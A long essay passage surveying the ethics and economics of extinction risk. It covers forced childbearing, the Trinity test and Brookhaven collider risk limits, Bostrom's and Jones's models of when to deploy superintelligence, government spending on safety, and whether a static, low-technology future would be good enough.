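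MacAskill sees the wide support for preventing extinction as a reason to work on improving the future instead. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, he argued, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of everyone in the country dying, while hardly anyone would pay to improve how people use distant stars. Other participants doubted that a figure meant for comparing ordinary safety measures could show what a country would pay to prevent its own destruction. MacAskill did not expect governments to spend that much. Still, if preventing extinction attracts far more money, an extra donation may achieve more by improving the future, even if preventing extinction matters more overall.

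### If too few people wanted children

The formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* counts freedom as part of what makes a future valuable. Many people also think of freedom as a right, which others may not violate even to bring about a better outcome. Suppose everyone is free to choose how many children to have, and people choose so few that humanity will slowly die out. Would governments be justified in forcing people to have more?

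Weighing the quality of the future against the risk of extinction can still favor forced childbearing. Suppose humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving if people choose freely whether to have children, and would certainly survive under compulsion, but compulsion would halve the value of the future. Compulsion then has an existential impact of +0.99 and a trajectory impact of −0.5, so it raises expected value by 0.49. Someone who rejected the strong world government because it made the future 5% worse would have to accept forced childbearing here, unless they also thought that people have rights that limit what others may do to get a better outcome. Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it leaves room for such limits.

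Finneron-Burns's contractualism gives more protection. On her view, nobody would be wronged if people freely chose to let humanity die out peacefully, but a woman whom the state forced to bear a child would have a serious complaint. Even if possible people also have some claim to exist, as Beard and Kaczmarek think, their numbers could not outweigh her complaint, because Scanlon's contractualism does not add complaints together.

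Contractualists would still have to consider the last generation. Its members might grow old with no one young enough to farm or look after them, and some who had no children might still have wanted humanity to continue. If their suffering were bad enough, they could have a strong complaint against a principle that left everyone entirely free to refuse to have children. But forcing people to bear children might be unnecessary if earlier generations could prepare for a smaller population, for instance by automating essential work.

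Jonas thought people have a duty to ensure that humanity continues. He accepted that this includes a duty to have children, though not necessarily for each individual. A society can meet this duty without compelling anyone as long as enough people want children. Frick also leaves the question open, since he does not say what humanity's final value gives people reason to do.

Benatar thinks that having a child always harms the child, but he supports a legal right to have children, at least in present conditions, partly because enforcing a ban would intrude intolerably on people's lives. Someone who thinks people ought to have children can oppose forced childbearing for the same reason.

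A population that shrinks through low birth rates also leaves a long time to try other measures. At an average of 1.66 children per woman, the figure in Geruso and Spears's projection, each generation would be about 79% as large as the one before, since keeping numbers steady takes about 2.1. A population of eight billion would take about 58 generations, or roughly 1,700 years, to fall to ten thousand. During that time, people who wanted humanity to continue could support parents with money, housing and childcare. Some people who did not want children might gladly pay for this through taxes.

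## Accepting some risk of extinction for knowledge, wealth or longer lives

A society that refused every avoidable risk of extinction would have to give up some scientific experiments, and perhaps some inventions that would make people richer or cure their diseases. Hardly anyone would refuse every such risk, but anyone who accepts a small risk for a large benefit has to say how small the risk must be and how large the benefit. Physicists were the first who had to answer that question.

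### The bomb test and the collider

In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and if this released energy faster than the burning air lost it, the fire would spread around the world. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues concluded that the fire would not spread. They conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

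The first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, took place in July 1945. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Buck reported that Compton had decided to call off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any calculation could have produced such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so he probably thought three in a million was about the most he could accept.

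About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of extinction comes to nearly 7,000 expected deaths. That risk might seem worth taking for a weapon that could end a war in which tens of millions died. If we also count the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's estimate, the expected loss is 30 billion lives.

Kent's main subject is a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. In 1999 some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical piece of matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. There was also evidence from observation, since cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. From this, and from how rarely stars explode, two groups derived upper limits on the risk over the collider's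 planned ten years. One group's main limit was two in 100 million. The other's, after revision, ranged from two in 100 billion to one in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

Both groups at first presented such limits as enough to show that the collider was safe. Kent multiplies them by the six billion people then alive, so a risk of two in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and a risk of one in 100,000 means 60,000. He thinks no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. He argues that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad, because people are normally averse to risk and losing everybody is at least as bad as the sum of the individual losses.

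One group wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, or 50 million runs of ten years each. At the upper limit of two in 100 million per run, the expected number of disasters would be one, so the limit did not rule out a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth in that time. The other group withdrew its reassuring remarks about the limits after Kent criticised them, and said that the theoretical arguments were sufficient. Kent does not dispute those arguments. The limits were upper bounds rather than estimates, and the true risk was zero if current theory is right.

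### How small is small enough

To find an acceptable limit on the collider's risk to the whole world, Kent extends a British standard for nuclear waste sites. The guidelines told operators to keep reducing the risk of a serious accident, which would typically kill about five people, until it fell below one in a million a year.

1. One chance in a million of killing five people is 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths a year.
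2. For a catastrophe that kills six billion people, the same number of expected deaths requires a risk of 5 × 10^-6 / (6 × 10^9), or about 10^-15 a year.
3. If ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^10 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^17 future lives. This is ten million times the present population in round numbers, so the acceptable risk falls by the same factor, to 10^-22 a year.

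Even the first limit, which excludes future generations, is millions of times stricter than the one the physicists had called safe. Kent favours counting future lives equally, but he admits that it is hard to say who is harmed if those people never exist.

Perhaps nobody could ever show that an experiment meets either limit, because the safety analysis might contain the kind of hidden flaw Bostrom warns about. Kent thinks it is too early to conclude that his standard would halt science. He says more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on the risk at Brookhaven, and he accepts that stricter rules would delay or prevent some experiments.

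Kent also accepts that his calculation leaves out benefits. An experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and if we count 10^17 future people as possible victims, we must also count them as possible beneficiaries. Suppose the experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of making every future life better by one part in a million. The expected gain is equivalent to 100 lives, which exactly offsets an extinction risk of 10^-15. Nobody can estimate such chances, so including future generations increases both the possible harm and the possible benefit without settling whether to run the experiment.

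Some people at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed a simpler rule called the asteroid test. It allows an artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from a large asteroid, which Kent puts at around one in a billion a year. He finds the test unpersuasive. Almost everyone now alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the danger. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, which would lower the natural risk.

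### The cost of waiting

Physics would have lost little by waiting a few years for a better safety case. The loss from delay is much larger if the technology would transform human life. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom pointed out that stars are burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He estimated that each century of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies means about 10^38 fewer lives, if minds can run on computers.

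Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Settlement could last for billions of years, so a delay removes only a small part of it, while extinction removes all of it. He wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. For example, suppose the future would last a billion years and each year would be equally valuable. Raising the chance of reaching it from 99% to 100% is then worth a delay of up to 1% of that time, or ten million years. Raising the chance from 50% to 51% is worth a delay of nearly twenty million.

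The comparison assumes that humanity is safe while it waits. At the 0.1% annual risk in the Stern Review, ten years of waiting would carry about a 1% risk of extinction, which would cancel the whole percentage point gained. So the argument supports delay only while the delay makes humanity safer overall.

On a person-affecting view, delay is bad for another reason. People now alive can benefit from a technology only if it arrives before they die, and nearly all of them would die during a delay of a century. Extinction would also kill them, so they still have reason to avoid it, but the billions of years that dominate Bostrom's calculation no longer count. He recognised in 2003 that speed matters much more on such a view.

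### Superintelligence and people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines this trade-off for AI far more capable than people, considering only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching it immediately raises life expectancy whenever

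(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If success raised people's remaining life expectancy by only 20 years, to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Few people would think that acceptable, so a higher average is not enough to justify a risk. Bostrom claims only that life expectancy would rise, and he then adds some factors that the simple model omits.

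The most important addition is the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk of failure is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. After one year it is 18%, so the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. But if people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5% of them die each year, so waiting is barely worthwhile. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for the same rate of safety progress.

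| How years of life count | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of delay | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life is twice as good after success | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and additional years matter less in a long life | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

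Waiting usually achieves too little to be worth the deaths if safety work makes very little progress, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very fast. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have a system ready to use, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. A treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would justify waiting longer, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

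On the total view, the main drawback of delaying AGI is that something else may destroy humanity first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of launching AGI. The best time to launch is once another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than the background risk would lower it.

In the example of a 20% launch risk that falls by a tenth each year, this means humanity should wait about 29 years if the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. By then, the launch risk would be just under 1%. On the person-affecting view, the best delay was eight months. At Bostrom's death rate, about half the people now alive would die during those 29 years, so only the shorter delay would give them a chance of a much longer life.

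Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of extinction of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, even for humanity as a whole. Selfish actors should accept a higher risk, so better safety techniques could lead them to launch and might not always make the world safer.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, one critic expected people to quote the paper in support of speed while ignoring its many qualifications. The reply was that the person-affecting view may be only one part of a more plausible ethical view, and is worth studying separately for that reason. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, for instance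 by moving the work to less careful countries.

### Wealth and longer lives

Much of Bostrom's result comes from longer lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should run to become richer. In his simple model, from *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a planner decides how many years to use an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but each year has a probability δ of killing everyone. Both the growth and the danger end when the planner switches the AI off.

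Each additional year of use raises consumption by g and puts a fraction δ of everything at risk. The planner should continue while

(value of a year of life) / (a year's consumption) < g/δ

Jones puts the ratio on the left at about 6 for Americans today. The ratio rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose by dying and an extra dollar means less to them. If the AI produces growth of 10% a year at a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so the planner should use the AI until the ratio reaches 10.

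How quickly it rises depends on a number economists call γ. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if γ is 1, by three quarters if γ is 2, and by seven eighths if γ is 3. The condition above then gives these results.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
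| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

So the acceptable risk falls from one in three to less than one in twenty if the benefit people get from extra wealth declines somewhat faster as they get richer. If the AI's annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, g/δ would be 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never use it.

When γ is greater than 1, there is a limit to how good wealth can make a life. If γ is 2 and consumption c is measured as a multiple of today's level, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people become. Someone offered unlimited wealth in return for a one-time risk of extinction should therefore refuse any risk above 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. If the gamble also doubled everyone's lifespan, success would be worth up to 14 for every 6 at stake, and the highest acceptable risk would rise to 1 − 6/14, or about 57%.

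Gains in life expectancy change Jones's result so much because extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so the two are in the same units. Additional years, unlike additional dollars, do not become less valuable as a person gets richer. Large falls in mortality can therefore make large risks tolerable even to someone who cares very little about becoming richer. The effect would be weaker if extra years also lost their value quickly, more steeply than in the last row of Bostrom's table.

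The length of the future makes no difference in Jones's simple model. Survivors keep their higher consumption forever, so doubling the length of the future doubles both the gain and the loss. Even someone who counts all future people could therefore accept the gamble. But this assumes that nobody would ever become richer without AI. If people would reach the same wealth a century later by safer means, AI only brings it forward, and the argument of "Astronomical Waste" applies again. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include other sources of growth and the option of pausing to improve safety. He later corrected an error in his code and found additional cases in which a pause is best.

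### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Unlike a patient who chooses dangerous surgery, anyone who runs a risk of extinction also risks the lives of people who have not agreed to it. Kent objects that physicists whom the laboratories had chosen to consult set the safety standard at Brookhaven. He wants limits on acceptable risk to be agreed before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and he wants experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. He thinks policy should follow the majority's view on whether future lives should count, regardless of his own.

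A majority can still impose a great deal of risk on everyone else, because people's interests differ. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to every life if it succeeded and kill everyone if it failed. A woman of eighty with 8 years left would have 28 if it succeeded, so she would gain life expectancy at any risk below about 71%. Her grandson, with 60 years left, would gain only if the risk were below 25%, so a launch at 50% risk would benefit her at his expense. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal, and that giving priority to the worst off would usually shorten the best delay. He adds that many grandparents would want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, and that some younger people would want to hurry for their parents' sake.

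Requiring everyone's consent would not solve the problem. One person could stop anything that carried the slightest risk, including work that made humanity safer, and people willing to accept the risk would die waiting for a treatment. Children cannot give informed consent, and neither can people who do not exist yet. On Finneron-Burns's contractualism, people who never exist have no complaint, so we compare the complaints of the young man who might die at twenty and the old woman who might miss her last chance of a longer life. His seems stronger, since the launch would take away years he could otherwise expect, while the delay would only deny her an uncertain benefit.

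The people who decide whether to accept a risk may also have personal motives for doing so, and Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence. A company that would keep much of the gain from a new technology, but bear only its own share of the harm from extinction, has good reason to accept more risk than other people would. This is a strong argument for letting people with less to gain decide how much risk is acceptable.

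### What the present generation should pay for safety

Governments already decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death, and they could apply the same standard to extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the American government's figure of $10 million a life to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight.

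In a preliminary version, Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The pandemic response shows that a country will make sacrifices on this scale, though that disease was already killing people. Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk from AI, but even a small reduction could justify it. Spending 1% of GDP for twenty years costs less than $20,000 per person, so if a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile when it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.2 percentage points.

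In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already requires governments to spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. In their view, a democracy should not base this spending on arguments about the far future, because those arguments imply that people now alive should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They think voters could accept a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, and they expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the far future.

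The difference appears once the cheap and effective measures are in place. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would save an expected 3.4 of about 340 million American lives, so by the usual valuations of a life, the United States should pay up to $34 million for it. Bostrom's estimate implies that the same reduction would also save an expected 100 million future lives, and counting them would raise the amount to a thousand trillion dollars. Shulman and Thornley think a government can ask its citizens to pay the first amount but not the second.

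## Whether a static or low-technology life would be good enough

If the greatest dangers come from new technology, people might be safest if they stopped inventing it. Someone who puts survival first still has to decide whether life in a society that did this would be good enough. How long such a society could last is a separate question, so for now we assume it lasts until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

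People who favour stopping have quite different lives in mind:

- Some would keep roughly the technology we have, hospitals included, and go no further.
- The Victorian philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill wanted wealth and population to stop growing while culture, morals and even machinery went on improving.
- Others would give up industry and go back to foraging or simple farming.

Bostrom classes two of these outcomes as permanent stagnation. One is "plateauing", in which progress levels off, perhaps a little above the present level. The other is "unrecovered collapse", in which humanity loses much of its technology and never regains it. A return to foraging would leave people in much the same position as a collapse would, even if everyone had chosen it.

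### Foragers' leisure

In the 1960s the American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins challenged the belief that people who live by hunting and gathering must be poor. In *The Original Affluent Society*, he argued that people can satisfy their wants either by producing much, as industrial societies do, or by desiring little. He thought foragers want only a few things and have simple tools that are good enough to get them. He concluded that such people can enjoy great material plenty "with a low standard of living" (reprinted in the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate*, 1979).

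His main evidence was how little time foragers spent getting food. According to the essay in Fifth Estate, reports on recent foragers in marginal environments suggest that adults spent an average of three to five hours a day producing food. *Primitive Affluence*, a postscript by the anarchist writer Bob Black, cites a later, revised count by the anthropologist Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung San of southern Africa. Lee found that a San adult spent only 2.2 to 2.4 hours a day hunting and gathering. One of the San asked Lee why they should plant anything when there were so many mongongo nuts in the world.

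Kaplan (2000), in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, reports that specialists had strong reservations about the data behind this picture. He asks how hard foragers work, how well they eat, and what "work" and "leisure" mean for them. The last question matters because Lee's figures cover only hunting and gathering, the San equivalent of a paid job. They leave out chores at the camp, and there are more of these without piped water or ready-made tools.

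Sahlins, in *Stone Age Economics*, went further and suggested that people in subsistence economies may have had healthier and more fulfilled lives than millions of people in rich ones. The claim about health is the hardest to believe, because roughly four in ten children died before the age of fifteen among the foraging peoples anthropologists have studied. At that rate, a couple needs about 3.3 births for two children to reach fifteen, so parents in a stable population lose more than one child on average, and a short working day does not make up for that loss.

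People could prevent some of these deaths without industry. Farmers who remembered that germs cause disease could boil their water and wash their hands, and vaccinating against smallpox once required little more than a blade and an infected cow. But they would have no insulin, no antibiotics and little hope of a safe caesarean. The case for a low-technology life is much stronger for a society that keeps modern knowledge than for one that forgets it.

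Foragers also need a lot of land. Suppose the Earth could support ten million of them. If the population fell only through low birth rates, at the 1.66 children per woman in Geruso and Spears's projection, it would take about 28 generations, or a little over 800 years, to get there from eight billion. A faster decline would probably mean that billions of people starved. So even someone convinced that foragers live well has no reason to welcome a sudden return to foraging.

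### Mill's stationary state

Economists before Mill dreaded the end of growth. Adam Smith assumed that ordinary people could only be comfortable while wealth was increasing, and J. R. McCulloch measured prosperity by high profits. Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, expected a stationary state to be considerably better than the society around him. He disliked the "trampling, crushing, elbowing" of people struggling to get on, and thought the best condition for human beings was one in which nobody is poor and nobody wants to be richer.

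Mill proposed that families have fewer children, so that the number of workers did not grow faster than the number of jobs. He also suggested that the law might limit what anyone could inherit to enough for a modest independence. Labourers would then be well paid, nobody would have an enormous fortune except one earned in a single lifetime, and many more people would have the leisure to "cultivate freely the graces of life". Mill also wanted to keep some of the Earth wild, because he thought people needed solitude and hated the idea of farmers ploughing up all of it to feed a larger but no happier population.

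Mill made an exception for poor countries, where he thought greater production still mattered. That exception would cover many countries today. If the world economy stopped growing now, the world would have to share its wealth far more equally to meet his condition that no one is poor.

Mill wanted capital and population to stop growing. He thought people would improve "the Art of Living" faster once they stopped worrying about getting ahead. He also thought inventors could work as successfully as before, but their machines would now shorten the working day. He doubted that the mechanical inventions made by then had lightened anyone's toil.

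Mill's society is hard to place in Bostrom's classification. It might reach technological maturity if its inventors kept working for long enough, since Bostrom requires a mature civilisation only to be able to develop advanced technologies quickly, not to use them. A small, contented people who had that ability but stayed at home would therefore not be stagnating, though their future could still be a flawed realization if they achieved only a small fraction of the value open to them. Whether Mill's ideal society would be an existential catastrophe thus depends on how much value we demand from a future, not on its technology.

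### A billion good years

Émile Torres posed a harder case for Bostrom in a 2020 paper, which readers discussed in the forum thread *Is existential risk a useless category?* In this thought experiment, technology advances for one more decade. Researchers find cures for diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and heart disease, and better ways to stop epidemics. Life expectancy rises to 95 worldwide, and the population settles at about eight billion. Then technological progress stops for good. People have more opportunities to fulfil themselves than ever before, and these conditions last for the next billion years, until the brightening Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

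Most people would probably be delighted to learn that this was going to happen. Yet by Bostrom's definition it is permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe, because of what else humanity might have done.

1. Eight billion people for a billion years comes to 8 × 10^9 × 10^9, or 8 × 10^18 years of life.
2. For a biological humanity that spreads through the reachable universe, Bostrom gives a lower bound of 10^34 years of life. He assumes that one planet for every thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. Each such planet provides 10^18 years of life, so the total implies about 10^16 of them.
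3. Torres's world is worth eight of these planets. Its share of the larger future is 8 × 10^18 / 10^34, or a little under one part in 10^15.

Bostrom admits that some of his inputs are debatable, but changing his estimate by a few orders of magnitude would hardly affect the comparison. If minds can run on computers, his lower bound rises to 10^54 life-years, and the share lived in Torres's billion years falls to about one part in 10^35. On the total view, if the lives are of similar quality, the value of Torres's billion years is negligible by comparison.

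Yet Bostrom's argument for preventing extinction already works with 10^16 lives on Earth, which is far less than 10^34 years of life. Torres's world would contain over eight times as many lives, about 8.4 × 10^16 of 95 years each. That future is therefore immensely valuable compared with extinction, even though it is close to worthless compared with a settled universe.

Torres had complained that, for total utilitarians who care about the far future, the difference between two outcomes that both fall short of utopia is negligible. One reader in the forum thread replied that there is no contradiction here, because the difference may be negligible compared with the difference between either outcome and utopia without being negligible in absolute terms. Similarly, we can say without being callous that a terrible thing that happens to one person is a negligible part of all the bad things that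 happen in the world in ten years.

That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but the arithmetic also has consequences for what people should do. Suppose everyone in Torres's world could take part in a gamble that gives them some chance p of settling the universe and otherwise kills them all painlessly. The gamble has the higher expected total whenever

p × 10^34 > 8 × 10^18

which is true for any p above 8 × 10^-16. Eight billion healthy people with a billion good years ahead of them should accept almost certain extinction for one chance in a quadrillion of something bigger. This is the kind of gamble that MacAskill called wild, and anyone who thinks that value has an upper limit, or who rejects fanaticism, can refuse it.

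The ratio of one in 10^15 does not show that Torres's future would be terrible, because it measures how far that future falls short of the best possible outcome, not how well people in it live. If astronomers discovered that the reachable universe was a thousand times larger than they had thought, the fraction of its potential that Torres's world achieved would be a thousand times smaller, but nobody in it would be worse off. A clearer description is that it would be a very good future that may also be a very large missed opportunity.

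Another reader in the thread instead defined an existential catastrophe as an event after which human welfare, or the quality of human values, stays far below the present level forever. A plateau above today's level would be at most a disappointment. The reader made an exception for permanently losing the ability to settle space, which would count as a catastrophe because it would make extinction inevitable. But extinction is inevitable anyway if the universe runs down, so its date must be what matters, and the exception brings back much of Bostrom's concern with how long and how large the future is. The standard also has a problem without the exception, because foragers 20,000 years ago could have used it to call a permanent halt at their own level a mere disappointment.

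*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that using one term for both extinction and stagnation makes the case against extinction less convincing. The post describes technological maturity as a means of creating as many conscious beings as possible, a goal that only people who accept the total view or something close to it want for its own sake. Most people do not. But people who reject the total view can also have a reason to object to stagnation. If progress stopped at a life expectancy of 95, people now alive would lose their chance of the much longer lives that superintelligence might bring.

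### Reasons to accept enough

A gifted pianist who becomes a contented village schoolteacher may have wasted her talent. According to *Remarks about longtermism*, a reply to one of Torres's essays, Torres thinks longtermists such as Bostrom reason from cases like this to the claim that nothing matters more than fulfilling humanity's potential. Torres calls the analogy between a person and humanity flawed. The pianist may regret her choice, but if everyone on Earth lives well, it is hard to say who has been let down.

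People who reject any duty to create happy people can most easily say that a static society would be good enough. On their view, the 10^34 years of life that nobody lives in Torres's world are no loss. But if future happy lives add no value, neither do the 8 × 10^18 years that people do live in that world, except for the years of people who will exist anyway. Someone who wants humanity to last a billion years but stay on Earth therefore needs another reason for wanting it to last. Frick's view could supply one, since he values a long history rather than a large number of people.

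The Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen held that we have reason to keep a valuable thing because it already exists, even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. For example, most people would not let a museum pulp a good old painting to make canvas for a slightly better one. Cohen thought a large enough gain could outweigh this bias in favour of what exists. Mogensen includes him among the philosophers who think that humanity itself is worth conserving in this way.

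Cohen's argument is a good reason to be careful about redesigning human beings, but a much weaker reason to stay on Earth, because settling Mars would not destroy anything that people here value about themselves. It also gives no more reason to stop now than at earlier times. A forager could have used it to defend his band's way of life against farming, and a farmer could have used it to defend village life against factories. They would have been right that something valuable would be lost. Most of us are still glad that they did not stop these changes, though we may be biased because our way of life replaced theirs.

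In *Why can't we accept the human condition as it existed in 2010?*, a January 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. described a world in which humans remain the dominant species for more than 10,000 years, nobody ever builds AGI or uploads a mind, and everyone grows up, ages and dies within about a century. H.F. asked what would be wrong with "a sustainable, Earthen existence for us and our descendants".

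One reader answered that it would not be terrible, apart from what happens to animals, but that a world with the new technologies would be much better. Another pointed out that the universe could hold far more minds on computers than human bodies, so anyone who thinks the 2010 world is nearly as good must give digital lives little or no value. H.F. accepted this, holding that to be human is to be biological, mortal and Earthbound, and that digitizing humanity would destroy it.

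Those three traits are not equally plausible as conditions of being human. Many people would hesitate to call a computer program human, but an astronaut born on the Moon would surely be one, and so would a woman who lived to 300. One commenter said that dying is bad and that researchers could try to extend life without building AGI. H.F. replied that ageing may be too hard a problem for unaided human intelligence, and that the wish to escape mortality leads people to run new risks of extinction. Even if H.F. is right about the danger, that does not show that a life of 80 years is better than a longer one.

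H.F. also argued that a smaller population is better because it contains less suffering. A commenter tested this by offering a choice between an eternal utopia, perfect except for one second of a mild headache, and an eternally empty universe. H.F. first chose the empty universe, in case serious suffering arose later in the utopia. After learning that it could not, H.F. found the utopia much more attractive but still thought the empty universe was the more morally rational choice. Someone who believes that has no reason to prefer the world of 2010 to an empty one. Yet elsewhere in the discussion H.F. called extinction uniquely tragic, and preferred the certain collapse of civilisation to developing AGI with more than a 5% chance of killing everyone. If extinction has zero value and we go by expected value, that preference implies that a collapsed civilisation is at least 95% as valuable as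 one in which AGI goes well. H.F. may instead give extinction a large negative value, but that is hard to reconcile with choosing the empty universe.

The most awkward reply for H.F. was that people in 2010 still wanted better houses, better medicine and faster ways to reach their families, as people had for at least 20,000 years. If wanting to improve things is part of the human condition, a society could preserve that condition only by letting people act on that desire. H.F. later added a note that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic, but did not say there that it would be undesirable.

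### What people would give up for good

Everyone still dies in Torres's world. With eight billion people and a life expectancy of 95, about 84 million die each year, and no later discovery will help any of them. Longer lives in a population of the same size would not add to the total years lived, since fewer people would be born. Someone who adds up years of wellbeing might therefore see no gain from doubling the human lifespan, but doing so would halve the number of deaths each year, which matters if each death is bad in itself.

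Animals may have more to lose from a permanent halt than people do. If American farms kept raising nearly nine billion broilers a year for a billion years, they would raise almost 9 × 10^18 chickens, which is more than the total number of years of human life in Torres's world. A society could end this without new technology by eating something else. Mill's stationary state allows that kind of moral progress, but a society whose habits were fixed along with its technology would not.

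A static humanity would also leave discoveries unmade. In a 1948 lecture on space settlement, the novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon asked why people should not "just stay put on our native planet and muck along as before". According to Crawford (2012), *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, he had little interest in the raw materials of other planets, and feared that they might make people too rich and turn them decadent. He valued new worlds because they would give people more room to develop their minds, their art and their awareness of the universe and of each other. But he thought people should aim at this whether or not they ever left the Earth. So on his account, a humanity that stayed at home could still pursue the most important things, though with less scope. Adams and Knutzen, who value humanity's unfinished work, would regret a halt to scientific work more than a halt to artistic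 or political work.

Bostrom's best argument against stopping is that people may be confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures open to them. They should therefore keep their options open until they understand more. The argument relies on what economists call "option value", the benefit of being able to choose later, and does not assume that bigger is better.

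Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely and can compare values between them. On the first, a modest life on Earth is the best possible future, worth 1, while spreading through space would spoil it and be worth 0.5. On the second, spreading is worth 1 and staying on Earth only 0.1. For her, staying has an expected value of 0.55 and spreading has an expected value of 0.75.

| Choice | If the modest life is best | If spreading is best | Expected value |
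|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for ever now | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Commit to spreading now | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wait, find out, then choose | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, waiting is best by a wide margin, even for someone who leans towards the modest life. The example makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that people are safe in the meantime, will learn the right answer and will act on it. It is also an argument against irreversible steps in either direction. A society can pause for a thousand years and still have its options if it keeps its libraries and laboratories, but it may lose them if it rebuilds human nature in a hurry. Bostrom himself says that the shortest route to more technology, insight and coordination may not be the best one.

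He also compares present-day humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad or drift through space for a long time, but one that burns just enough fuel to hover will crash when the fuel runs out. The comparison supports pressing on only if modern civilisation is using up something it cannot replace and people cannot move safely to a way of life that lasts without it. In Torres's world, where conditions stay good for a billion years, people already have such a way of life.

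A permanent halt also raises the question of who should decide on it. *Democratising Risk* argues that the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk does not represent most people's preferences. If most people want healthy lives on a pleasant planet, the few who want to settle the galaxies have no right to risk everyone's future to do so. But a vote today to stop progress for ever would also bind future generations, who could far outnumber the voters. Of the 8.4 × 10^16 people in Torres's billion years, only about one in ten million would be alive when progress stopped.

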